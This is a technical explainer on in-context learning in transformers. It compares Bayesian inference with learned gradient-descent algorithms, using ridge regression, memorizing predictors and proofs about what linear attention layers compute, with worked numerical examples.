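# Bayesian inference and learned algorithms as explanations of in-context learning

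## In-context learning and its two explanations

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to improve its predictions using examples in its input, the prompt, while its weights stay fixed. Given the text "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →", a capable language model will very likely continue with 12. The prompt doesn't state the rule "multiply by three", so the model has to work it out from the two examples.

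*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the language model GPT-3, made the ability widely known. The paper tested GPT-3 with as many worked examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. Performance rose with the number of examples, even though the model's weights stayed fixed. GPT-3 had been trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text, which does not obviously explain why it could learn from examples.

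Two explanations of in-context learning have dominated. The Bayesian explanation is that the network infers which of the tasks behind its training data the prompt comes from, and predicts accordingly. The learned-algorithm explanation is that training has given the network a general learning procedure, something like fitting a line to data, which it applies to the examples in the prompt. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods that adapt to context, still lists both as hypotheses about a mechanism that nobody fully understands.

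### What a transformer does with a prompt

A transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors, turns each item of the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of $L$ layers. In each layer an attention step first lets every position collect information from the positions before it. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. For the attention step the layer computes three vectors from each position $i$, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, by multiplying with weight matrices. Position $i$ then receives

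$$u_i=\frac{e^{s_{i1}}v_1+\dots+e^{s_{ii}}v_i}{e^{s_{i1}}+\dots+e^{s_{ii}}},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where the score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$, and $m$ is the number of coordinates in a key. This is a weighted average of the values, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, stresses that its weights depend on the prompt itself. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. Since the weight matrices are the same for every prompt, whatever the network picks up from the examples must sit in the vectors that it computes along the way.

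### The posterior predictive, and why training leads to it

A task is the hidden rule that generates the examples of one prompt. In the prompt above it is a slope $w$, with $y=wx$. A task prior is a probability distribution over tasks, held before any example comes into view. Suppose that 2 and 5 are the only possible slopes, that they are equally probable, and that each $y$ carries Gaussian noise of variance 1. Then comes the example 1 → 3. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each slope by the probability of the example under that slope, and rescales. Slope 2 missed by 1 and now has probability 0.82; slope 5 missed by 2 and has 0.18. This updated distribution is the posterior. The posterior predictive averages over all tasks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

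$$p(y\mid x,S)=\sum_{w}p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid S),$$

with $S$ for the examples so far. At $x=4$ its mean is $0.82\cdot 8+0.18\cdot 20\approx 10.2$.

A network that fully minimizes its pretraining loss has to output this quantity. Take squared loss and write $f(S,x)$ for the network's prediction. For any one prompt the expected loss splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(S,x)-y)^2\mid S,x\big]=\big(f(S,x)-\mathbb{E}[y\mid S,x]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(y\mid S,x).$$

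The variance does not depend on the network. The other term is zero only when $f(S,x)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid S,x]$, the posterior mean. The prior in that expectation is the distribution of tasks in pretraining. A flexible enough network can set its output for each prompt separately, so minimizing the average loss over prompts means minimizing it for each one. Language models train on log loss, where the expected loss is similarly the sum of an entropy that the network cannot change and a divergence that is zero only when the network reproduces the whole posterior predictive distribution.

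The Bayes-optimal predictor for a given task prior is the one with the lowest expected loss under that prior. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, describe it as what a model with unlimited data and compute would become. This argument does not specify how the network computes its outputs, and the network need not use Bayes' rule. It also constrains those outputs only on prompts that pretraining could have produced.

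Real networks come close to this ideal in small cases. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced a method that samples datasets from a chosen prior, trains a transformer on them, and uses its outputs as an approximate posterior predictive. Panwar and colleagues trained a transformer on a mixture of two families of linear functions in 10 dimensions, one with a first weight of 3 and the other with a first weight of −3. The exact posterior mean for this mixture is a weighted sum of the two families' posterior means, and the weights shift as examples come in. The transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of the exact posterior mean at every prompt length. Panwar and colleagues argue from this that the network doesn't need to recognize the family in a separate step before solving the problem.

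Other comparisons gave similar results. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), small transformers matched exact posteriors to within a fraction of a bit on two synthetic tasks, though the error grew steadily with position on sequences longer than those in training. In *Universal priors* (2026), a transformer's distance from the exact Bayes estimator was small compared with that estimator's own excess error. Apart from the longer sequences, the prompts in these tests came from the networks' training distribution. The derivation predicts agreement with Bayesian inference on that distribution, but a good general-purpose algorithm might have agreed there too.

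### The Bayesian explanation

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits the first Bayesian interpretation to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They note that documents are coherent. A Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to run from name to nationality to occupation, so a model must infer the type of document to predict the next word well. In their account of pretraining, each document has a latent "concept", which corresponds to the task. The concept is drawn from a prior and sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a chain of unobserved states that generates the text. They assume that the language model fits this distribution exactly, so it continues a prompt according to the posterior predictive distribution, averaging over concepts. The remaining statistical question is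 whether the posterior settles on the right concept.

Xie and colleagues prove that the posterior can settle on the right concept even though prompts are unlike ordinary text. A prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German, then Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, and then asks about Marie Curie jumps from a nationality to a new name, which biographies rarely do. After $n$ examples, the likelihood of a wrong concept relative to the right one is $\exp(n\,r_n)$, where $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. The tokens within each example provide evidence against the wrong concept, but the unnatural joins between examples can introduce error. If the evidence outweighs this error for every wrong concept, $r_n$ has a negative limit, the posterior weight of the wrong concepts goes to zero, and the most probable output becomes the correct one as $n$ grows. Longer examples help because they provide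 more evidence per join.

To test this, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, GINC, with five concepts and about 10 million tokens. Transformers trained on it learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning disappeared when the pretraining data held only one concept. It also disappeared when the prompts came from five concepts absent from pretraining, as one would expect of a predictor whose prior covers only the original five.

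The theory assumes an exact fit, but networks with similar losses can differ in how well they learn in context. In the version of GINC with the smallest vocabulary, an LSTM (an older, recurrent kind of network) had a slightly higher validation loss than a 16-layer transformer (1.35 against 1.33) but much higher in-context accuracy (96% against 85%). Prompts are rare under the pretraining distribution, so a small difference in loss is a poor guide to how a network will handle them.

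### The learned-algorithm explanation

The rival explanation grew out of experiments that used numbers instead of text. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) asked whether a transformer could learn a class of functions in context, that is, whether it could use examples to predict $f(x)$ at a new $x$ for most functions $f$ in the class. Their main case was linear functions of 20 variables, $y=w^\top x$, with $w$ and every $x$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. They trained a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters from scratch on 32 million prompts, each with a new $w$.

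They used least squares as their benchmark. Yao and colleagues recount that Legendre first published the method and Gauss later justified it. It picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual outputs. For the prompt at the start of this section, it gives $w=(1\cdot 3+2\cdot 6)/(1^2+2^2)=3$ and a prediction of 12.

Gradient descent reaches the same answer by repeatedly correcting a guess. Each step moves the guess a small distance in the direction that reduces the error most steeply. With a first guess of 0 and a step size of 0.2 on half the mean squared error, the first three updates for the same prompt give 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, each halving the distance to 3. Neither method requires information about which tasks occurred in pretraining.

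The transformer's error stayed close to that of least squares at every prompt length. Scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, compared with 0 for least squares. Memory cannot explain this, because even the best match among the 32 million weight vectors from training would have left an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues concluded that the network encodes a learning algorithm, "at least for the distribution used to generate the training prompts".

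When the example inputs were confined to one orthant, a region where each coordinate keeps a fixed sign, and the query came from elsewhere, the error after 40 examples was still only 0.004, which rules out the possibility that the network was looking up the nearest example. But tripling the size of the inputs raised the error to 0.58. The accuracy of least squares doesn't depend on the scale of its inputs, so the network was computing something that agrees with least squares only near the kind of data it had trained on.

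The procedure also varied with the pretraining tasks. A transformer trained on linear functions with only 3 non-zero weights out of 20 beat least squares and came close to Lasso, a variant of least squares that favours zero weights. After 10 examples, the transformer's error was 0.09 and Lasso's was 0.08. When the tasks were depth-4 decision trees, the transformer's error after 100 examples was 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard tree-boosting program. If these networks run algorithms, pretraining has fitted those algorithms to the tasks.

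Akyürek and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues next investigated, in 2022, which algorithm a network runs in the linear case. Panwar and colleagues summarize this work as showing that a transformer with one attention layer learns to carry out one step of gradient descent.

### The linear-regression test bed

Most later studies use a noisy version of the linear problem, for which Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, give a clean set-up. The experimenter draws $T$ weight vectors from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, once, and these are the only pretraining tasks. Each training prompt uses one of them, picked at random, with fresh inputs and fresh noise:

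$$y_i=w^\top x_i+\varepsilon_i,\qquad x_i\sim\mathcal N(0,I_d),\quad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The network predicts every $y_i$ from the examples before it, and its loss is the squared error averaged over positions. Their standard case uses $d=8$, $\sigma^2=0.25$ and prompts of up to 16 examples. They then test the network on new data from the $T$ pretraining tasks and, separately, on new tasks from the full Gaussian.

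This toy problem is useful because we can compute the Bayes-optimal predictor for two different priors. The first prior covers only the $T$ pretraining tasks. The second is the whole Gaussian, for which the optimal predictor is ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large weights. An experimenter can then compare the network's outputs with both predictors on each prompt.

### Where the two explanations conflict

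The Bayesian explanation specifies the output that the network should give for each prompt, which depends on the pretraining tasks. The learned-algorithm explanation specifies a procedure, such as least squares, that would work on any linear task, whether or not it occurred in pretraining. Both explanations can be correct, since the network may use the procedure to compute the Bayesian output. In Garg and colleagues' main experiment, the weights are Gaussian and there is no noise, so least squares (in the version that picks the smallest weights when several fit) gives the posterior mean, which is also the Bayesian output.

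The two explanations predict different answers when there are few pretraining tasks and the prompt comes from a new one. Under the earlier prior, which allows only slopes 2 and 5, the examples 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 put more than 99.9% of the posterior weight on slope 2. The Bayesian prediction at 4 is therefore 8.01, while least squares gives 12. Further examples with slope 3 would only shift the posterior further toward slope 2. The Bayesian prediction is still reasonable by the pretraining loss, because if the only slopes are 2 and 5, data that look like slope 3 are most probably slope 2 plus noise. Raventós and colleagues ask whether in-context learning can solve fundamentally new tasks or only retrieve the ones seen in pretraining.

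Early experiments gave some evidence for each explanation. Xie and colleagues' transformers failed on concepts outside the five they were trained on. Garg and colleagues found that a network trained on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors did nearly as well on new vectors as one trained on 32 million, even though the best match among the 10,000 would have left an error of about 0.5.

That second result is weaker evidence against the Bayesian explanation than it appears. Without noise, none of the 10,000 pretraining tasks could have produced a prompt from a new weight vector, so the pretraining loss did not constrain what the network did on such prompts. The set-up of Raventós and colleagues includes noise, so every pretraining task gives every prompt some probability, however small. The loss therefore has a definite minimizer on new tasks too, and one can measure how much it differs from the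 answer of ridge regression.

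## When the Bayesian answer and ridge regression are the same formula

Because ridge regression is the Bayes-optimal predictor for Gaussian tasks, a network whose outputs match it fits both explanations of in-context learning equally well. The value of such a match as evidence depends on why the two formulas are the same and what makes them differ.

Suppose a prompt has one input variable and two examples, 1 → 1.1 and 2 → 1.8. The noise variance is $\sigma^2=0.25$, and the slope $w$ is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2=1$. Least squares does not use this prior and estimates the slope as $(1\cdot1.1+2\cdot1.8)/(1^2+2^2)=4.7/5=0.94$.

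### Ridge regression as a posterior mean

In general, stack the $n$ inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the outputs in a vector $y$. The prior $w\sim\mathcal N(0,\tau^2I)$ has a density proportional to $\exp(-\|w\|^2/2\tau^2)$. With Gaussian noise, the probability of the outputs given $w$ is proportional to $\exp(-\|y-Xw\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

$$p(w\mid S)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big[\|y-Xw\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\|w\|^2\Big]\Big).$$

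The expression in square brackets is exactly what ridge regression minimizes when its penalty is $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. So the posterior is highest at the ridge solution. The exponent is quadratic in $w$, which makes the posterior a Gaussian, and the highest point of a Gaussian is also its mean. Setting the gradient of the bracket to zero gives

$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

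The posterior covariance is $\sigma^2(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}$. At a new input $x$, the expected output is $\hat w^\top x$, because the output is linear in $w$ and the new noise averages to zero.

In the example, the penalty is 0.25 and the posterior mean is $4.7/5.25=0.895$, about 5% closer to zero than the least-squares slope. Raventós and colleagues use the same two variances, and so the same penalty. This penalty applies when the squared errors are summed, and it stays the same as the prompt gets longer. Some papers, including *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018), divide the sum by $n$, so the matching penalty becomes $\sigma^2/(n\tau^2)$.

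At least three different procedures lead to the posterior mean of 0.895. The first solves the linear system directly. The second updates the Gaussian belief about $w$ one example at a time. After 1 → 1.1 the mean is 0.88 and the variance 0.2, and after 2 → 1.8 the mean is 0.895 and the variance 0.048. The third runs gradient descent on the ridge objective, including the penalty. With a step size of 0.1 on half the objective, it comes within 0.001 of the answer in ten steps. Only the second procedure applies Bayes' rule explicitly. A network's agreement with ridge regression therefore does not show which of these procedures it carries out, if any.

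### Other Gaussian priors and the noiseless limit

The derivation barely changes for a Gaussian prior with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Completing the square gives

$$\hat w=\Big(\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}+\Sigma^{-1}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2}+\Sigma^{-1}\mu\Big).$$

With centred inputs and outputs, this is the benchmark that Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, use for prompts whose distribution differs from pretraining. An equivalent form is easier to read:

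$$\hat w=\mu+(X^\top X+\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}X^\top(y-X\mu).$$

The predictor starts from the average task $\mu$ and fits a ridge regression to the residuals. If the prior mean in the example were 0.5 instead of 0, the answer would be $0.5+2.2/5.25=0.919$. The prior covariance sets a separate penalty for each direction. Where the prior variance is 0.01, the penalty is 25 instead of 0.25, and it takes a lot of data to move the estimate away from $\mu$ along that direction.

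As the noise variance goes to zero, so does the penalty. If the examples determine $w$ uniquely, ridge regression then turns into least squares, and the prior drops out. With fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit perfectly and the prior still has to choose among them. For $\mu=0$ and $\Sigma=\tau^2I$ one can rewrite the ridge formula as

$$(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y=X^\top(XX^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}y,$$

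whose limit, for linearly independent inputs, is $X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$, the shortest vector that fits the data. This is why least squares was already the Bayesian answer in the noiseless experiment of Garg and colleagues. Under a general Gaussian prior the limit is the perfect fit that minimizes $(w-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(w-\mu)$, so a network trained on tasks with unequal variances should not pick the shortest vector even when there is no noise.

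### The memorizing predictor

Now suppose that the prior covers only $T$ stored tasks $w_1,\dots,w_T$, each with probability $1/T$. Write $E_k$ for the total squared error of task $k$ on the prompt:

$$E_k=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-w_k^\top x_i)^2.$$

The noise terms are independent Gaussians, so the probability of the outputs under task $k$ is a product of $n$ Gaussian densities, which equals $(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-n/2}\exp(-E_k/2\sigma^2)$. The constant in front and the prior probability $1/T$ are the same for every task, so both cancel when Bayes' rule rescales the total to 1. The posterior mean is

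$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{k=1}^{T}p_k\,w_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{\exp(-E_k/2\sigma^2)}{\exp(-E_1/2\sigma^2)+\dots+\exp(-E_T/2\sigma^2)}.$$

This weighted average of the stored tasks is the memorizing predictor, known in the regression literature as dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error). The generalizing predictor is its counterpart for the full Gaussian prior, ridge regression with $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$.

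Suppose the only stored slopes are 0.5 and 1.5. On the example prompt, slope 0.5 misses by 0.6 and 0.8, for a total squared error of 1.00. Slope 1.5 misses by 0.4 and 1.2, for a total of 1.60. Their weights are $e^{-2}$ and $e^{-3.2}$, which normalize to probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, so the posterior mean is about 0.73. Ridge regression gave 0.895 for the same two examples and noise.

Both predictors use the same summary of the prompt. Multiplying out $E_k$ and dropping the part that all tasks share gives

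$$p_k\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{w_k^\top X^\top y-\tfrac12\,w_k^\top X^\top X\,w_k}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

So the memorizing predictor, like ridge regression, depends on the prompt only through $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$, which are 5 and 4.7 in the example. But ridge regression's prediction is linear in $X^\top y$, while the memorizing predictor puts $X^\top y$ through a softmax, the same normalized exponential that turns attention scores into attention weights. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, point out that softmax-weighted averages over stored items also appear in image-generating diffusion models and in models of associative memory.

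More data can widen the gap between the two predictors' answers, as it did in the earlier example with stored slopes 2 and 5. If the prompt contained each of the two examples five times, ridge regression would give 0.931 and the memorizing predictor 0.50. Lower noise has a similar effect. As the noise approaches zero, the memorizing predictor converges to whichever stored task fits best, while ridge regression converges to the least-squares fit.

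Matching the prior's mean and variance does not close the gap. The slopes 0.5 and 1.5 have mean 1 and variance 0.25, and a Gaussian prior with the same mean and variance gives $(4.7+1)/6=0.95$, even further from 0.73 than the earlier ridge estimate. The linear rule that gives this estimate is also the best predictor linear in $y$ for the two-slope prior. As Ali and colleagues observe for ridge regression, the average squared error of a linear predictor depends only on the first two moments of the prior and the noise, so the same linear rule is optimal for every prior with those moments. The memorizing predictor does better on the stored tasks because it also uses the shape of the prior beyond its mean and variance.

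Turnbull and Simon develop this into a relation between the two formulas, in which the generalizing predictor is roughly a truncated version of the memorizing one. They break the memorizing predictor into polynomials in the entries of the prompt. The terms up to degree three depend on the mean and covariance of the stored tasks. These terms alone come close to ridge regression when the prompt is long compared with the dimension and the task covariance is close to that of the full Gaussian. The higher-degree terms that separate the predictors involve skewness, kurtosis and other statistics that are zero for a Gaussian.

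As $T$ grows, the stored tasks approximate the Gaussian they were drawn from more closely, and by the law of large numbers the memorizing predictor converges to ridge regression. Convergence can be very slow, so the two formulas give measurably different answers over a wide range of $T$. In the standard set-up of Raventós and colleagues, with eight dimensions, the posterior under the full Gaussian prior after 16 examples is about a seventh as wide as the prior in a typical direction. Very roughly, it covers one part in $7^8$, or six million, of the region where tasks lie. With far fewer than a few million stored tasks, usually none is close enough to the ridge solution to approximate it. Raventós and colleagues computed the distance between the two predictors on new tasks at $T=2^{20}$, about a million, and found that it grows significantly as the dimension $d$ rises toward 32.

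Raventós and colleagues also consider an intermediate prior, which replaces each stored task with a narrow Gaussian of variance $\epsilon^2$ centered on it. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of ridge regression estimates, each pulled toward a different stored task. In the example, Gaussians with $\epsilon^2=0.25$ centered on 0.5 and 1.5 give estimates of 0.867 and 1.033, with weights 0.55 and 0.45, so the posterior mean is 0.94. A network that falls between the memorizing and generalizing predictors could therefore still be Bayes-optimal for some prior, so a fair test also has to compare it with the Bayes-optimal predictors for intermediate priors.

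### Gradient descent and early stopping

Suppose instead that a network runs ordinary gradient descent on the examples, with no penalty, and stops after a fixed number of steps. A later section takes up whether transformer layers act as such steps. On half the squared error, starting from zero, each step is

$$w_t=w_{t-1}+\eta X^\top(y-Xw_{t-1}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta=0.1$ the example gives $w_t=0.5\,w_{t-1}+0.47$, and the successive slopes are 0.47, 0.705, 0.8225, 0.881 and 0.911. They are on their way to 0.94 and pass the Bayesian answer of 0.895 between the fourth step and the fifth.

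To compare the two methods in general, look at one eigenvector of $X^\top X$ at a time. Let $s$ be its eigenvalue, which measures how much the inputs vary in that direction, and let $\hat w_{\text{LS}}$ be the least-squares weight along it. Each gradient step multiplies the remaining distance to $\hat w_{\text{LS}}$ by $1-\eta s$. Starting from zero, $t$ steps therefore give

$$w_t=\big[1-(1-\eta s)^t\big]\,\hat w_{\text{LS}},\qquad\text{whereas ridge regression gives}\qquad \hat w=\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\,\hat w_{\text{LS}}.$$

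For $\eta s<1$, both methods shrink the least-squares solution, and they shrink it more where the inputs vary less. In the example, $s=5$, so the ridge factor is $5/5.25=0.952$. The gradient-descent factor is 0.9375 after four steps and 0.969 after five.

One can always choose a penalty that makes the factors equal in a given direction. Solving for it, and dividing the noise variance by the result, gives the variance of the Gaussian prior under which $t$ gradient steps would be the Bayesian answer:

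$$\lambda_t(s)=\frac{s}{(1-\eta s)^{-t}-1},\qquad \tau_t^2(s)=\frac{\sigma^2\big[(1-\eta s)^{-t}-1\big]}{s}.$$

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, use this equivalence to interpret MAML, a method that trains a starting point from which a few gradient steps fit a new task. They conclude that, for linear models with squared error, the parameters reached after those steps are exactly the peak of a posterior. The prior mean is the starting point, and the prior covariance depends on the step size, the number of steps and the covariance of the inputs. Fleming (1990), in *Equivalence of regularization and truncated iteration in the solution of ill-posed image reconstruction problems*, had already related penalties to stopped iterations for matrices of full rank. Santos (1996), in *Equivalence of regularization and truncated iteration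 for general ill-posed problems*, extended the result to matrices without full rank, which arise when a prompt has fewer examples than dimensions.

The dependence on the inputs is a serious problem for a Bayesian reading, since a task prior cannot depend on the prompt. In the test bed, moreover, the experimenter draws the inputs independently of the task, so seeing the inputs alone should not change anyone's beliefs about $w$. Compare the example prompt with a second one whose inputs are 1 and 1, so that $s=2$. The implied prior variances, for $\eta=0.1$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, are:

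| Gradient steps | Slope on the example prompt | Implied prior variance, inputs 1 and 2 | Implied prior variance, inputs 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.470 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.705 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.823 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.911 | 1.55 | 0.26 |

A reasoner who used four steps on both prompts would have to believe that slopes have variance 0.75 when the inputs are 1 and 2, but 0.18 when they are 1 and 1. The same conflict can arise within a single prompt with several dimensions, because each eigenvector of $X^\top X$ has its own $s$ and so its own implied variance.

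A non-Gaussian prior would not resolve it. For one input variable, Tweedie's formula gives the posterior mean as $\hat w_{\text{LS}}+(\sigma^2/s)\,(\log m)'(\hat w_{\text{LS}})$, where $m$ is the density of least-squares slopes across all tasks. Gradient descent multiplies $\hat w_{\text{LS}}$ by a constant. The posterior mean does the same only if $(\log m)'$ is linear, in which case $m$ and the prior are both Gaussian, and the prior has the variance in the table. So no fixed prior makes four steps of gradient descent give the posterior mean on both prompts.

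Large steps break the equivalence. If $\eta s=1$, a single step lands on the least-squares solution, which corresponds to an infinitely wide prior. If $\eta s$ is between 1 and 2, the first step overshoots the least-squares slope, which no posterior mean under a zero-mean Gaussian prior can do. The equivalence holds better with small steps and early stopping. When $\eta st$ is much less than 1, the implied prior variance is close to $\sigma^2\eta t$, whatever the value of $s$, and gradient descent behaves like ridge regression with $\lambda=1/(\eta t)$.

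Ali and colleagues bound the effect of this mismatch in the limit of infinitesimal steps, called gradient flow, where the shrinkage factor becomes $1-e^{-us}$, with $u$ for the step size times the number of steps. No choice of $\lambda$ as a function of $u$ makes this equal to $s/(s+\lambda)$ for all $s$. Yet they prove that with $\lambda=1/u$ the expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, for any inputs and any true weights. The bound follows from comparing the two sources of error in each direction. The error from shrinking the true weight is never larger under gradient flow, since $e^{-us}\le 1/(1+us)$. The error from noise can be larger because gradient flow shrinks less, but only by a factor of up to 1.69, the square of the largest ratio between the two shrinkage factors (about 1.30). When both methods are tuned optimally and errors are averaged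 over tasks from the prior, the ratio of gradient flow's error to ridge regression's is between 1 and 1.22. It cannot fall below 1, since the best ridge regression has the same average error as the Bayes estimator for Gaussian tasks.

In the example, gradient descent stopped after four steps has an expected squared error in the slope of 0.0479, averaged over tasks and noise, against 0.0476 for ridge regression. On the prompt with inputs 1 and 1, however, its error is 0.211, against 0.111 for ridge regression. An experimenter who tested a network only on prompts like the first would struggle to tell stopped gradient descent from Bayesian inference. Prompts whose inputs vary in scale or direction make the two much easier to distinguish.

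### Limits of the identity

Ridge regression gives the mean of the Bayesian posterior predictive distribution, but not its spread or shape. The ridge estimate depends on the two variances only through their ratio, so with $\sigma^2=1$ and $\tau^2=4$ the example would still give 0.895, but the predictive variance at $x=3$ would be 2.71 instead of 0.68. The memorizing predictor's distribution at $x=3$ has two peaks instead of a single bell curve, a large one near 1.5 and a smaller one near 4.5, and its mean of 2.19 lies between them. A network trained on squared loss outputs one number per query, so a match with ridge regression shows only that the network has the right mean.

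The right penalty also depends on the noise variance. If that variance were 1 and the prior variance still 1, the Bayesian estimate for the example would be $4.7/6=0.783$, and a predictor that kept the penalty of 0.25 would have an expected squared error about 10% higher than the Bayesian one. In the test bed the noise variance is the same for every prompt, so training can build the right penalty into the weights. If it varied from prompt to prompt, a Bayesian predictor would have to infer it from how far the examples fall from a line. The amount of shrinkage would then depend on the outputs, and the posterior mean would no longer be ridge regression with a fixed penalty.

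Finally, the argument that turned the minimum of a penalized error into a posterior mean relied on a property of Gaussians, that the peak and the mean coincide. For a Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to $\exp(-|w|/b)$ in each coordinate, the posterior peaks at the minimum of

$$\tfrac12\|y-Xw\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{b}\sum_j|w_j|.$$

This minimum is the Lasso estimate, which is the posterior mode, whereas the posterior mean minimizes expected squared loss. On the example prompt, with a Laplace prior of variance 1, both estimates are 0.869 to three decimal places, because nearly all of the posterior lies on the positive side of zero, where it has a Gaussian shape. If both outputs are 0.1 instead, the Lasso estimate is exactly 0, while the posterior mean is about 0.047. The posterior mean is almost never exactly zero under this prior, since it averages over many non-zero weights.

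The mode and mean also differ for the memorizing predictor. In the example, its mode is the stored slope 0.5 and its mean is 0.73. So a network that applies only the most probable pretraining task is not Bayes-optimal for squared loss, unless the posterior puts nearly all its probability on that task. Similarly, a close match with the Lasso on the sparse tasks of Garg and colleagues does not show that a network is Bayes-optimal, because the Lasso is not the posterior mean when exactly three weights are non-zero. Raventós and colleagues also trained transformers on tasks from a Laplace prior, for which the optimal predictor is the posterior mean, but the ridge formula does not give that mean.

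## Proofs about what attention layers compute

Proofs that start from the formula of an attention layer can reveal more about a network's procedure than finding that its predictions match those of ridge regression. Most of these proofs are about linear attention, which omits the softmax. One can prove that some setting of the weights makes the layer take a step of gradient descent, that the setting with the lowest pretraining loss does so, or that training reaches that setting. Each claim needs its own proof, but people often cite a proof of the first as if it established what training produces.

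### A layer that takes one gradient step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a simple construction. Each example goes into a single token $(x_i,y_i)$, and the query goes into a token $(x,0)$, with a zero in the slot for the unknown output. Linear attention adds to each token $e_j$ a sum of the examples' values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the token's query vector:

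$$e_j\leftarrow e_j+\sum_{i=1}^{n}(k_i\cdot q_j)\,v_i.$$

Now choose the weight matrices so that keys and query vectors keep only the input, $k_i=(x_i,0)$ and $q_j=(x_j,0)$, while values keep only the output, with its sign flipped and a factor $\eta$ in front: $v_i=(0,-\eta y_i)$. The match between example $i$ and the query is then $x_i\cdot x$, and the query's output slot changes from 0 to $-\eta\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top x$. A final sign flip gives the prediction

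$$\hat y=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_i^\top x=(\eta X^\top y)^\top x.$$

The vector $\eta X^\top y$ is what one step of gradient descent on half the prompt's squared error produces from a starting guess of zero. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over examples, so their step size is $n$ times larger.)

For the earlier prompt (1 → 1.1, 2 → 1.8, with a query at 3 and $\eta=0.1$), the matches are 3 and 6 and the values are −0.11 and −0.18, so the layer adds $-0.33-1.08=-1.41$ to the query's output slot. After the sign flip, the prediction is 1.41, which is 3 times the slope of 0.47 from one gradient step. The layer also changes the example tokens' outputs from 1.1 and 1.8 to 0.63 and 0.86, which are the errors left by a slope of 0.47. The layer changes the data rather than the network's weights, but the remaining regression problem is the same as after a weight update, so a further layer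 could take the next step.

If the initial guess $w_0$ is not zero, the values become $(0,\eta(w_0^\top x_i-y_i))$ and the query token must start as $(x,-w_0^\top x)$. Something must write this negated initial prediction into the query token before the layer runs.

The construction also assumes that each input and its output share a token, whereas an ordinary prompt puts them in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one earlier attention layer can copy each output into its input's token. When they trained a two-layer network on prompts with separate tokens, its loss came to match that of one step of gradient descent, not two. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token, as expected if that layer does the copying.

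Statisticians would call this "one step of gradient descent" kernel smoothing, because the prediction is a sum of the example outputs, each weighted by the similarity of its input to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the smoothing view is limited because it comes from looking at a single layer. But for one layer, the two descriptions give the same formula, so a proof about that formula cannot support one over the other.

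Results of this kind show only what a network can compute. *Learning without training* (2025) derives a similar one-step equivalence by another method and accurately labels the result an "existence proof". A sufficiently flexible network can represent many algorithms, so the existence of weights that implement one of them is weak evidence that a trained network has those weights.

### The best setting of one linear layer

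Two theorems identify the weights that minimize the pretraining loss. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) assumes standard Gaussian inputs, standard Gaussian task weights and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. It proves that every global minimizer for a single linear-attention layer predicts $\eta\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top x$ for a specific step size $\eta$. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) omits the noise but allows Gaussian inputs with any covariance $\Sigma$. Its minimizer takes one gradient step with a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the step differently in different directions.

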